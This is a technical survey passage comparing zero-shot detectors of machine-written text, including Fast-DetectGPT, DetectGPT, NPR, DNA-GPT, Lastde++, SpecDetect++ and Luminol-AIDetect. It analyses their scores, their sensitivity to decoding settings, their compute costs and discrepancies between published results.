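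Some differences in word choice do not affect the score. Zhou and colleagues imagine a kingdom whose language has two words, "yes" and "no". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, both have the same log-probability, and every passage's numerator is zero. The score then cannot distinguish the model from a person who says "yes" nine times in ten, although counting the words would. If the model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, the same person averages 0.12 per token above the alternatives, and so scores as more machine-like than the model's own output.

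### Two accounts of which text is the outlier

When Zhou and colleagues sampled text from the source model's exact probabilities, their scores matched the theory. At other temperatures, the distribution of scores kept its shape but shifted towards a positive mean. They conclude that their limit on missed machine texts still holds and is more cautious than necessary. This is true for a positive shift, but a setting that flattens the probabilities would shift the scores the other way, and the detector would then miss more machine text than the limit allows.

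SpecDetect++, the sampling version of *SpecDetect*, compares how strongly the token log-probabilities fluctuate in the passage and in its contrast samples. The paper's stated intuition is that machine text is typical of its samples and human text is the outlier. Bao and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which human text scores about 0, like its alternatives, and machine text stands out at about 3.

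The SpecDetect++ explanation fits text sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities, since the passage and the samples then have much the same origin. But the paper also argues that machine text fluctuates less because decoding mostly restricts models to a narrow set of likely tokens. If so, machine text should fluctuate less than samples drawn from the full distribution, which would make it an outlier as well. A high AUROC can't show whether machine text resembles the samples or is an outlier, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where zero falls.

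### How much the subtraction and the division contribute

Machine text can score above its alternatives because of how it is decoded. How well a detector can pick up this difference also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Adding the entropy reduces this variation. On ChatGPT's news articles, it lowered the token-level standard deviation from 2.19 to 1.63.

If the gap between human and machine averages stayed the same, and tokens varied independently, this reduction would help as much as making the passage 1.8 times longer. But the gap shrinks on ChatGPT text. Entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.27 there, where guessing would give 0.5, so ChatGPT's passages mostly had lower entropy than the human ones. Adding the entropy therefore removes part of ChatGPT's lead in log-probability along with the noise. This probably helps explain why Fast-DetectGPT beat the likelihood test only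 narrowly on ChatGPT but by a wide margin on the five open models, where entropy was uninformative.

Dividing by the standard deviation barely changes the accuracy, but without the common scale it provides, a typical score of 3 would mean nothing.

### The settings behind the published results

Bao and colleagues do not state a decoding setting for their main white-box results, in which each source model also did the sampling and scoring. They ran separate tests of temperature, top-k and top-p on the same five models and three datasets. In the last column, GPT-J does the sampling and GPT-Neo 2.7B does the scoring, whichever model wrote the text.

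| Decoding setting | Likelihood | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT, white-box | Fast-DetectGPT, surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results (not stated) | 0.8683 | 0.9554 | 0.9887 | 0.9677 |
| Top-k, 40 | 0.8948 | 0.9584 | 0.9921 | 0.9765 |
| Top-k, 30 | 0.9229 | – | 0.9961 | – |
| Top-p, 0.96 | 0.9317 | 0.9648 | 0.9982 | 0.9925 |
| Top-p, 0.90 | 0.9670 | – | 0.9997 | – |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.9780 | 0.9646 | 0.9995 | 0.9987 |
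| Temperature 0.6 | 0.9972 | – | 0.9996 | – |

Tighter sampling settings make detection easier, as the theory predicts. At a temperature of 0.6, even the plain likelihood test is almost perfect, so a benchmark built from such text would hardly distinguish a good detector from a crude one.

The main results are closest to the row for top-k sampling with 40 tokens. Going from 30 tokens to 40 lowers the results of both the likelihood test and Fast-DetectGPT, and the main results are slightly lower still. A slightly looser truncation would fit these numbers, but another setting might too, and the paper doesn't settle which was used. Typical machine scores of 3 are hard to explain with unaltered sampling.

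Bao and colleagues conclude that their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, works consistently across decoding strategies. But every setting they list makes text more predictable by concentrating probability on likely tokens. Their tests show that the detector handles these settings, but they did not test any that make text less predictable.

Other papers report different white-box figures for the same detector. On the same five source models, Zhou and colleagues measured averages of 0.80 on news, 0.86 on Wikipedia text and 0.89 on stories, while Bao and colleagues measured 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. One clear difference is that Zhou and colleagues gave each model the first 120 tokens of the human text instead of 30, so more of each machine passage was human writing. If human tokens add nothing to the score on balance, a passage that would have scored 3 scores only 1.5 when half of it is human.

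Decoding may also partly explain why detection scores differ between source models. *SpecDetect* reports that, with GPT-J as the surrogate, the likelihood test scored 0.69 on text from Llama 2 13B and 0.97 on text from Llama 3 8B, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.78 and 0.97. Zhou and colleagues also found Llama 3 8B text easy to detect, with Fast-DetectGPT scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on five datasets, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 on Qwen2.5 7B. A lower temperature or tighter truncation for Llama 3 would produce a jump of this kind, but the model's training might too, and the published scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

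### Settings that defeat the score

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested a much wider range of settings. The researchers took 2,000 human-written English texts from 11 domains and used Llama-3.2-3B to generate 37 counterparts to each, one per decoding configuration. One configuration was unaltered sampling, and the other 36 came from six families of adjustment. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both used the source model together with its instruction-tuned version, so they had nearly ideal access. The zero-mean result doesn't apply exactly to such a pair, because the reference distribution belongs to a different model from the one that wrote the text.

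Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Binoculars 0.998 with settings that favour likely tokens, but they fell as low as 0.17 and 0.002 with settings that push the output towards rarer words. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector still separates the two groups but ranks machine text as more human than human text. A second threshold that flags suspiciously surprising text could catch some of it. Values near 0.5 are worse, since no threshold helps. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.44 in one configuration, where its scores for human and machine text overlapped almost completely.

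Many of the worst failures involved text that a reader would reject at once. The most extreme settings produced nonsense, with grammatical errors and even switches of language. The configurations whose vocabulary was about as varied as that of human writing are more worrying for a teacher or an editor. In three of these, Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.78 and 0.84 and Binoculars between 0.77 and 0.92, which is too low to justify accusing an individual.

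The study also linked the failures to high entropy. The correlation between Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC and the average entropy that the detector's main model assigned along the text was −0.94, while the correlation between AUROC and how far a setting moved the probabilities from the model's own was only 0.05. This fits the theory, in which the direction of the change decides the sign of the score. Heavy truncation, for example, moves the probabilities a long way but makes text easier to detect.

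To build the decoding settings into the detector, the researchers replaced its main model with an equal mixture of all 37 altered distributions. This raised the AUROC slightly in the configurations that already worked, in one case from 0.947 to 0.971, but the configurations that had failed still failed.

A trained classifier adapted better. When the researchers trained one on text from a single family of settings, its accuracy on some other families was close to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised it to at least 95% on each. However, average accuracy fell to 72% when they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source.

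## Counting the cost against methods that call a model many times

The compute a detector needs depends mainly on how many times it runs a language model for each passage. Fast-DetectGPT needs one or two forward passes, while multi-call methods need a new run for every rewritten or regenerated version of the passage, from ten to a couple of hundred in total. Bao and colleagues set out to speed up three multi-call methods from 2023: DetectGPT, NPR and DNA-GPT.

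### Rewriting the passage a hundred times

To make each rewrite, DetectGPT blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words in the passage are missing. T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, then fills them with new words. Mitchell and colleagues took the 15% figure from BERT, an earlier gap-filling model. They chose two-word spans after testing lengths of two, five and ten words on news articles.

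A 200-token passage contains about 150 English words, so DetectGPT makes 11 gaps in it for each rewrite. T5 reads the gapped passage in one pass but writes the replacements one token at a time, producing about 40 tokens including the markers that separate them. For each passage, DetectGPT needs 100 T5 runs and 101 scoring runs, one for each rewrite and one for the original.

A way of rewriting that took less computation would help, but Mitchell and colleagues got poor results when they filled the gaps with random words. Larger versions of T5 worked better than smaller ones. Mitchell and colleagues used T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, for most experiments, and T5-11B for text from GPT-NeoX and GPT-3. They also suspect that T5 becomes less reliable when it has to fill 20 or more gaps at once, which happens in passages longer than about 270 words. Filling the gaps in several rounds might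 solve this, but it would take more T5 runs.

Each rewrite needs its own scoring run because its new words change the context for the words that follow. A program can reuse the model's computation for the tokens before the first change, but this saves little because, with 11 gaps scattered at random, the first comes on average a twelfth of the way through the passage.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, kept DetectGPT's rewriting step but replaced log-probability with log-rank. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of candidates, so the most probable token has rank 1 and a log-rank of 0. Their score, the normalized perturbed log-rank or NPR, is

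$$\text{NPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log r_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(i)})}{\log r_\theta(x)},$$

where $K$ is the number of rewrites and $\log r_\theta$ stands for the average log-rank of a text's tokens. If a passage has an average log-rank of 0.8 and its rewrites average 1.2, the score is 1.5. Su and colleagues expect higher scores for machine text, on the view that small rewrites disturb it more than human text. They made 50 rewrites by default, while Bao and colleagues made 100 when they tested NPR. Each rewrite costs the same as in DetectGPT.

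### Regenerating the ending

In *DNA-GPT*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues cut a passage short and have a model write new endings, an approach they call divergent n-gram analysis. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes the cut as falling at the midpoint. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The black-box version counts the n-grams that the new endings share with the original ending, and the white-box version compares the probabilities of the new and original endings.

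The method relies on a model's tendency to repeat its own phrases. If the original ends "her hives against the moon" and a new version ends "her hives against the frost", the two share the three-word runs "her hives against" and "hives against the". Many shared runs suggest that a machine wrote the passage.

Bao and colleagues generated ten new endings per passage. The *ExaGPT* (2025) experiments used ten for closed models and five for open ones, and gave the detector the original prompt and temperature, which a teacher wouldn't know. For a 200-token passage, ten endings of 100 tokens each make 1,000 generated tokens. A program can generate the ten endings in parallel, but this still takes 100 steps in sequence.

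DNA-GPT's accuracy also depends heavily on how the source model's text was sampled. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* reports that the method did badly on text from Llama-3.2-3B, except at low temperatures or small values of top-p. A model that samples from a wide range of words seldom produces the same phrase twice, so the new endings share little with the original. The researchers think the poor result arose because their setup was too different from the intended one, in which a GPT model identifies ChatGPT's writing.

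### Arithmetic and memory for 200 tokens

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPT-Neo 2.7B therefore needs about 1.1 trillion operations for a 200-token passage. The estimates below apply the same rule to the other methods, with GPT-Neo 2.7B as the scoring model. They assume that T5-3B uses half its parameters to read the passage and half to write the replacements.

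| Method | Model runs per passage | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo alone | 1 forward pass | 1.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-J for sampling | 2 forward passes | 3.5 |
| DNA-GPT, white-box | 10 endings of 100 tokens, 1 forward pass | 7 |
| DetectGPT or NPR, 100 rewrites | 100 T5 runs, 101 forward passes | 180 |

Fast-DetectGPT does very little computation beyond its forward passes. The exact formula takes less than a ten-thousandth as many operations as the forward pass. Drawing 10,000 samples takes longer than its operation count suggests, and Bao and colleagues cut running time by about 10% by using the formula instead.

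Whether Fast-DetectGPT needs less memory than DetectGPT depends on the models used. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-Neo 2.7B takes up 5.4 gigabytes, T5-3B takes 6 and GPT-J takes 12. DetectGPT with T5-3B and GPT-Neo therefore needs 11.4 gigabytes, while Fast-DetectGPT needs 5.4 with GPT-Neo alone and 17.4 with GPT-J as well. Xu and colleagues used GPT-J for both sampling and scoring, partly to save GPU memory.

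The data take up much less space than the models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability table for 200 tokens takes up 40 megabytes at four bytes per entry, and 10,000 samples take up another 16 megabytes at eight bytes per token. DetectGPT produces a table of this size for every rewrite in a batch, so a batch of ten takes up 400 megabytes. It uses only one entry from each row.

### The 340-fold timing test

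Bao and colleagues timed DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT on news passages from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, with machine text from their five open models. They used one A100 graphics processor and excluded the time needed to load the models. Across the five runs, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours), even though it processed its 100 rewrites in ten batches. Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds (about four minutes), which is about 340 times faster.

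If only the scoring runs counted, the ratio would be about 100. Including T5's work raises the ratio of arithmetic operations to roughly 165 when Fast-DetectGPT uses a single model. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because T5 generates replacement tokens one after another, whereas the processor handles all 200 positions at once in a scoring run. At each T5 step, the processor reads more than a billion parameters from memory to produce one new token per rewrite, which takes far longer than the amount of arithmetic would suggest. The ratio would therefore differ with other hardware, software or batch sizes.

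Bao and colleagues don't state how many passages they timed. Their accuracy tests used 500 machine and 500 human news passages for each of five models. If the timing test covered the same 5,000 passages, DetectGPT took 15.8 seconds per passage and Fast-DetectGPT took 0.047. At those speeds, a school with 2,000 essays would wait almost nine hours for DetectGPT and about a minute and a half for Fast-DetectGPT. If they timed only the machine passages, both times per passage would double.

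### What the extra runs buy

The slower methods were also less accurate in Bao and colleagues' tests. The table gives average AUROC. Each of the five open models scored the text it had generated, while GPT-Neo 2.7B scored the text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. LRR, another method from Su and colleagues, divides a passage's log-probability by its log-rank.

| Method | Runs per passage | Five open models | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
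|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 forward pass | 0.8683 | 0.9364 | 0.8212 |
| LRR | 1 forward pass | 0.9299 | 0.8518 | 0.7096 |
| DNA-GPT | 10 new endings | 0.8513 | 0.8836 | 0.7648 |
| NPR | 100 rewrites | 0.9645 | 0.7869 | 0.5910 |
| DetectGPT | 100 rewrites | 0.9554 | 0.8223 | 0.6228 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1 or 2 forward passes | 0.9887 | 0.9615 | 0.9061 |

On the open models, DetectGPT and NPR gained some accuracy from their rewrites, beating the likelihood test and LRR. DNA-GPT, which samples ten endings, scored lower than the likelihood test, which needs only a single forward pass. On ChatGPT and GPT-4, the likelihood test beat all three multi-call methods. Averaged over those two models, DetectGPT scored 0.7225 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.9338.

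DetectGPT did slightly better than Fast-DetectGPT on news passages from the open model GPT-Neo 2.7B, with 0.9914 against 0.9885, and, in an additional test, on news from BLOOM 7.1B, a 2022 model. But Fast-DetectGPT had the higher average on the five models even when it used surrogates, so it beat DetectGPT with less access to the source models and less computation. The tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 were smaller, with 150 machine passages for each model and type of text, but the gap between the two methods there is much too wide to be due to chance.

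### A rerun in which DetectGPT did worse

Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap when they reran the two methods for their Lastde++ paper. On GPT-2 text, they measured an AUROC of 0.934 for DetectGPT, lower than the 0.992 Bao and colleagues had measured. Mitchell and colleagues had reported 0.99 on each of the same three types of text, and Su and colleagues' results average 0.989 with only 50 rewrites.

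The other detectors help to narrow down the cause. Both teams tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, OPT-2.7B and GPT-J in the white-box setting, on news, Wikipedia and story passages. These are the averages over the four models:

| Method | Bao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| LRR | 0.943 | 0.945 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.992 | 0.992 |
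| NPR | 0.979 | 0.932 |
| DetectGPT | 0.971 | 0.895 |

Results for four of the six methods agree to within half a percentage point, so Xu and colleagues' passages were not harder to classify in general. Only the two methods that rewrite the passage with T5 did worse, which suggests that the rewriting step caused the difference.

One possible explanation is a weaker version of T5. Su and colleagues compared T5-3B with the smaller T5-large, using 100 rewrites and averaging over six models. T5-large lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.845 and NPR's from 0.932 to 0.889. Those drops, 0.076 and 0.043, are close to the 0.076 and 0.047 in the table. But Xu and colleagues state that they used T5-3B with 100 rewrites, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

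Their choice of passages is another possible explanation. They removed texts shorter than 150 words, and if the remaining texts were long enough, T5 may have had too many gaps to fill at once. This too would affect only DetectGPT and NPR.

Other explanations fit less well. Xu and colleagues used 150 pairs of texts for each dataset, so chance could shift an average over three datasets by roughly 0.01. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would lower DetectGPT's score by about 0.02 and would not affect NPR, which has no such step. The published settings aren't enough to identify the cause, but the rerun probably makes DetectGPT look worse than it is. On GPT-2 text, Fast-DetectGPT's lead is 0.005 in Bao and colleagues' results and 0.061 in Xu and colleagues'.

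### What each method needs from the model

DetectGPT's main remaining advantage is that it needs only the total log-probability of each text. NPR needs the rank of every token, and Fast-DetectGPT needs the full next-token probabilities or an estimate of them, such as the one *Glimpse* provides. The n-gram version of DNA-GPT needs no probabilities, so it works with any chatbot that will continue a text.

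Detecting GPT-3's text is one test of how much this access helps. Mitchell and colleagues ran DetectGPT with GPT-3's own log-probabilities and got an AUROC of 0.84 on news, 0.87 on stories and 0.84 on answers to biomedical questions. Bao and colleagues used GPT-J and GPT-Neo 2.7B as surrogates and got 0.94, 0.95 and 0.72. The surrogates were good enough for news and stories, but on biomedical answers, having GPT-3's log-probabilities made up for DetectGPT's cruder method.

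That access costs money, because scoring a 200-token passage and its 100 rewrites means paying a service to process about 20,000 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues cut their test sets from 500 examples to 150 for these experiments to save money. The operator of a closed model could avoid the problem by computing the Fast-DetectGPT score from its own probabilities and returning it to the user. Bao and colleagues expect this would add little to the cost of the service.

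### Predicting most of the scores

Someone who pays for each scoring run could also try to use fewer runs. The 100 rewrites of a passage share most of their words, so their scores are closely related. In *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2023) score a handful of rewrites with the language model and predict the scores of the rest. The "surrogate" in their title is this predictor, not a substitute language model.

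Their predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It measures the similarity of two texts with BertScore, which compares them using the BERT model. If $y$ lists the log-probabilities measured so far, the predictions for the other rewrites are

$$\bar{f} = K_{*}\left(K + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y,$$

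where $K$ contains the similarities among the scored texts, $K_{*}$ contains the similarities between the unscored texts and the scored ones, $\sigma^2$ allows for noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the measured scores, and the weights depend on the similarities.

The program starts with the original passage and one random rewrite. It fits the Gaussian process, finds the rewrite whose score is most uncertain, scores that rewrite with the language model and fits the process again. It repeats these steps until it reaches its query limit, then predicts the scores of 200 rewrites and computes DetectGPT's measure from them.

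The table compares the AUROC achieved with a few queries, including the one for the original passage, to DetectGPT's AUROC with 200 queries. Llama 2 and Vicuna are open models from 2023. The source model did the scoring.

| Source model and text | Surrogate, 2 queries | Surrogate, 4 queries | DetectGPT, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, news | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.580 |
| Llama 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.707 | 0.757 | 0.455 |
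| Llama 2 13B, stories | 0.619 | 0.900 | 0.427 |
| Vicuna 13B, news | 0.886 | 0.929 | 0.935 |
| Vicuna 13B, Wikipedia | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.757 |
| Vicuna 13B, stories | 0.929 | 0.979 | 0.967 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that their method, with four queries, outperforms DetectGPT with 200 on both model families. But in their results, DetectGPT does slightly better on news text generated by Vicuna 13B.

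The size of the improvement on Llama 2 is harder to explain. The predictor is supposed to approximate DetectGPT's measure, so its accuracy should be close to DetectGPT's, but it scored 0.900 and DetectGPT scored 0.427. Miao and colleagues expect the two methods to perform similarly when queries are plentiful. They also found that their estimate of the measure is usually higher than DetectGPT's, because the rewrites they select tend to have lower log-probabilities than random ones. With so few queries, the method apparently computes a somewhat different quantity, which happens to separate these texts better.

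The comparison also uses a weak version of DetectGPT, for which Miao and colleagues made the rewrites with T5-large. On news, Wikipedia and story text from the same Llama 2 model, Bao and colleagues measured 0.811, 0.551 and 0.840 for DetectGPT, and 0.935, 0.877 and 0.994 for Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT needed no rewrites and scored higher than the surrogate method in all three cases.

Results on GPT-2 are closer to what an approximation should achieve. With T5-3B making the rewrites, the surrogate method averaged 0.897 with five queries and 0.932 with ten, against 0.860 and 0.909 for DetectGPT. On stories, the surrogate method reached 0.98 with 50 queries, while DetectGPT needed about 150. The method therefore saves queries on GPT-2, but far fewer than the Llama 2 results suggest.

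Running time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of queries, because T5 still has to write 200 rewrites for every passage, and the program has to use BertScore to compare them and refit the Gaussian process after each query. Each choice of rewrite also depends on the scores so far, so the queries can't run in parallel, a limitation Miao and colleagues acknowledge. The method makes most sense when the scoring model is very large or charges by the query.

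### Comparing a passage with one shuffled copy

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shuffles a passage instead of having a model rewrite it. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence. It then runs GPT-Neo 2.7B over the original and the shuffled copy to calculate the perplexity of each. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token.

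They expect shuffling to damage machine text more, which they describe as locally smooth but without an overall plan. In the texts they studied, shuffling typically raised the perplexity of machine text to four or five times its original value, while the perplexity of human text rose by only 20 to 60% in most cases. The program turns the two perplexities into features such as their sum, difference and ratio. For each feature, it checks whether the observed value is more common among machine texts or human texts, then classifies the passage by majority vote.

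For those comparisons, La Cava and Tagarelli fitted the distributions to human and GPT-3 texts from RAID, a public benchmark, separately for each of eight genres. They call the method zero-shot because it doesn't involve training a neural network, but it needs labelled examples of human and machine text, and the user has to know which genre a passage belongs to.

Differences in length and layout may also account for part of the gap. In the fitting data, the GPT-3 texts were shorter than the human ones in all eight genres, with an average of 133 words against 420 for books. Shuffling the words of a one-sentence paragraph disrupts it far more than swapping whole sentences does.

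On RAID texts from 11 models, La Cava and Tagarelli's method wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 1.7% and missed 4.4%, and Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%. But La Cava and Tagarelli searched for one configuration that minimizes false alarms and another that minimizes misses, so a school, which would have to choose one configuration, may not get both of their method's figures.

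Whether Luminol-AIDetect takes less computation than Fast-DetectGPT depends mainly on the number of passes and the size of the models. Its two passes of GPT-Neo 2.7B over 200 tokens take about 2.2 trillion operations. That is less than the 3.5 trillion for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but twice as many as for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo alone. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that their method avoids adding up probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but the model has to compute a sum over the whole vocabulary in either case, because softmax divides by one to give any token its probability. The extra sums in Fast-DetectGPT are tiny compared with a forward pass.

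## Choosing what to measure on each sample

Fast-DetectGPT measures the log-probability of the passage and of each contrast sample, but the sampling step works with any score that a program can calculate for a text. If $S$ is such a score, the general sampling discrepancy is

$$\mathbf{d}_S(x) = \frac{S(x) - \tilde{\mu}_S}{\tilde{\sigma}_S},$$

where $\tilde{\mu}_S$ and $\tilde{\sigma}_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ over the contrast samples.

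Setting $S$ to the log-probability gives Fast-DetectGPT. Multiplying $S$ by a positive constant doesn't change the result, because it scales the mean and standard deviation of the samples' scores by the same factor. So the total log-probability and the average per token give the same result.

Two passages can have the same average log-probability but differ in how much the log-probability varies from token to token. For example, every token in one might have a log-probability of −2, while the tokens in the other alternate between −0.1 and −3.9. Lastde++ and SpecDetect++ are both designed to use this variation. They start from the token probability sequence, which is the list of the tokens' log-probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ in order. For a contrast sample, each entry is the log-probability of the sample's token given the preceding tokens of the original passage, so one forward pass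 is still enough for all the samples.

In Fast-DetectGPT, the numerator averages zero for text drawn from a model's unaltered probabilities when that model also does the sampling and scoring. This holds for any score that adds up one term per token, but it may not hold for a score that combines tokens, because an odd word changes the predictions for the words after it in a real passage but not in a contrast sample. The resulting shift from zero seems to be small in practice. On Wikipedia text in the white-box setting, Xu and colleagues found that Lastde++ scores averaged around 0 for human passages and around 4 for machine ones.

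### Lastde++ and the similarity of neighbouring windows

Lastde is the score without sampling, and Lastde++ is its sampling discrepancy. Xu and colleagues borrowed the central quantity, diversity entropy, from work on detecting faults in rotating machinery. The calculation has five steps:

1. Smooth the sequence by replacing it with averages over $\tau$ neighbouring tokens. At scale 1 the sequence stays as it is, at scale 2 each entry is the average of two neighbours, and so on up to scale $T$.
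2. At each scale, slide a window of $s$ entries along the sequence, one entry at a time.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each window and the next. It equals 1 if the two windows have the same proportions and falls towards 0 as their patterns diverge.
4. Sort the similarities into $B$ equal bins between −1 and 1, and calculate the entropy of the shares $P_i$ that fall into each bin:

$$\mathrm{DE}(\tau) = -\frac{1}{\ln B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} P_i \ln P_i.$$

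5. Divide the average log-probability by the standard deviation of the entropies across the scales:

$$\text{Lastde}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \ell_j}{\operatorname{std}\left(\mathrm{DE}(1), \dots, \mathrm{DE}(T)\right)}.$$

A passage of seven tokens is enough to show the steps, with windows of three entries, ten bins and three scales.

| Scale | Sequence | Similarities | Diversity entropy |
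|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, −1, −4, −1, −1, −2 | 0.82, 0.50, 0.50, 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −1, −1, −2.5, −2.5, −1, −1.5 | 0.92, 0.83, 0.91 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, −2, −2, −2, −1.33 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0 |

At scale 1, the similarities fall into three different bins. Smoothing evens out the jump to −4, so at the other two scales the similarities all fall into the top bin and the entropy is zero. The three entropies have a standard deviation of 0.21 and the average log-probability is −1.57, so the Lastde score is about −7.4. Full-length passages score nearer −40 because their standard deviation is much smaller, mostly between 0.04 and 0.08 in one set of stories.

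Diversity entropy measures how varied the fluctuations are, not how large they are. Doubling every log-probability leaves all the similarities unchanged. A sequence that alternates between −0.1 and −3 has an entropy of zero, because every pair of neighbouring windows has the same similarity. Half of the bins are always empty, because log-probabilities are never positive and so two windows of them can't have a negative similarity.

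Xu and colleagues justify the Lastde score by arguing that human text fluctuates more abruptly than machine text. In six pairs of examples, the human text had higher entropy across the scales, and entropy tended to fall for both kinds of text as the scale increased. But Lastde divides the average log-probability by how much the entropy varies between scales, not by how high it is. Because the average log-probability is negative, a larger divisor moves the score towards zero, which is the machine end. Text whose entropy varies more between scales is therefore more likely to be classed as machine-generated, and the argument about abrupt human writing doesn't explain why it should be.

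However, the ratio works better than either of its parts alone. On text from GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-2.7B, with GPT-J as the surrogate, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.668 for the average log-probability and 0.768 for the divisor.

Lastde also has three settings: the window size, the number of scales and the number of bins per token. Lastde uses windows of three entries, five scales and ten bins per token, while Lastde++ uses windows of four, 15 scales and eight bins per token. The choice can affect the score considerably. For closed models, Xu and colleagues changed Lastde's settings, including raising the number of scales from five to 15, and measured 0.813 on GPT-4 Turbo text. *SpecDetect* reports 0.761 for Lastde with the default settings. Both papers report the same scores for the likelihood test and Fast-DetectGPT.

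### SpecDetect++ and the energy of the sequence

SpecDetect treats the token probability sequence as a signal, like a sound recording. It first centres the sequence by subtracting the mean, which gives $\ell'_m = \ell_m - \bar{\ell}$. Then it applies the discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. With positions numbered from 0 and $i$ as the imaginary unit, the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the passage is

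$$X_k = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \ell'_m \, e^{-2\pi i k m / n}.$$

The energy at frequency $k$ is $|X_k|^2$. The second half of the frequencies mirrors the first, so the score is the total energy over the first half, $E = \sum_{k=0}^{n/2} |X_k|^2$. A higher score suggests a human writer, unlike in Fast-DetectGPT, where a higher score suggests machine-generated text.

Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, shows what this total measures:

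$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} |X_k|^2 = n \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} (\ell'_m)^2 = n^2 \operatorname{Var}(\ell).$$

Centring makes $X_0$ zero, and the remaining energies come in equal pairs. For an odd number of tokens, half the frequencies therefore hold exactly half the energy:

$$E = \frac{n^2}{2} \operatorname{Var}(\ell).$$

This is the variance of the sequence multiplied by $n^2/2$, where $n$ is its length. When $n$ is even, one frequency has no partner, which adds about half a percent for a typical passage of 200 tokens.

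SpecDetect's score is thus the variance of the token log-probabilities. A program can compute it by squaring and adding the deviations, without a Fourier transform, and shuffling the sequence would hardly change it. Total energy contains no information about frequency, although the SpecDetect paper argues that the frequency domain exposes a difference that noise obscures in the original sequence. The paper's comparison of six features supports interpreting the score as variance. The three features based on energy separated human from machine text, while the three that describe the speed and shape of the fluctuations overlapped heavily.

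They also tried adding up the energy in short overlapping windows. By the same theorem, this is a weighted sum of the same squared deviations, so its 0.97 correlation with total energy is unsurprising. It was slightly less accurate as a detector, with an average AUROC of 0.880 against 0.888 for total energy.

Variance is a sensible measure because squaring gives unlikely tokens a lot of weight. In a passage with a mean log-probability of −2, a single token at −10 adds 64 to the sum of squared deviations, as much as 64 tokens that each lie one unit from the mean. Decoding settings that cut off unlikely tokens remove these large contributions.

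The factor of $n^2$ is a weakness of SpecDetect outside a controlled test. With the same variance, a 400-token essay has four times the energy of a 200-token essay and so looks more human. This problem didn't show up in the tests because each human text and its machine counterpart had the same length. SpecDetect++ avoids the problem because every contrast sample is as long as the passage, so the factor cancels when the program divides by the standard deviation.

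### Which scores need real samples

The exact formula for Fast-DetectGPT works because log-probability is a sum with one term per token. The total log-rank and the transformed log-probabilities in AdaDetectGPT are also sums of this kind. LRR divides one sum by another, so its average can't be found by dividing the averages of the two sums.

An exact calculation is impractical for Lastde because the order of the tokens affects the result at every scale, so the program can't treat each position separately. With windows of four entries, each similarity at scale 1 depends on five consecutive tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations of five tokens. At scale 15, each similarity depends on 19 tokens. Even knowing the average of every similarity would not be enough, because Lastde then groups the similarities into bins and applies a logarithm, a standard deviation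 and a division. Lastde++ therefore draws real samples, 100 by default, and calculates the score of each.

The developers of SpecDetect++ draw 100 samples too, but they could have avoided it. Write $Q = \sum_m (\ell'_m)^2$ for the sum of squared deviations. It involves products of at most two positions at a time, and for independent draws the average of such a product is the product of the averages. With the means $\tilde{\mu}_j$ and variances $\tilde{\sigma}_j^2$ that Fast-DetectGPT already computes, the average over all contrast samples is

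$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{Q}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \sum_j \tilde{\sigma}_j^2 + \sum_j \left(\tilde{\mu}_j - \bar{\mu}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of the $\tilde{\mu}_j$. The first part comes from chance in the draws and the second from differences between positions. The variance of $\tilde{Q}$ also has an exact formula, though a longer one that requires the third and fourth powers of the log-probabilities at each position.

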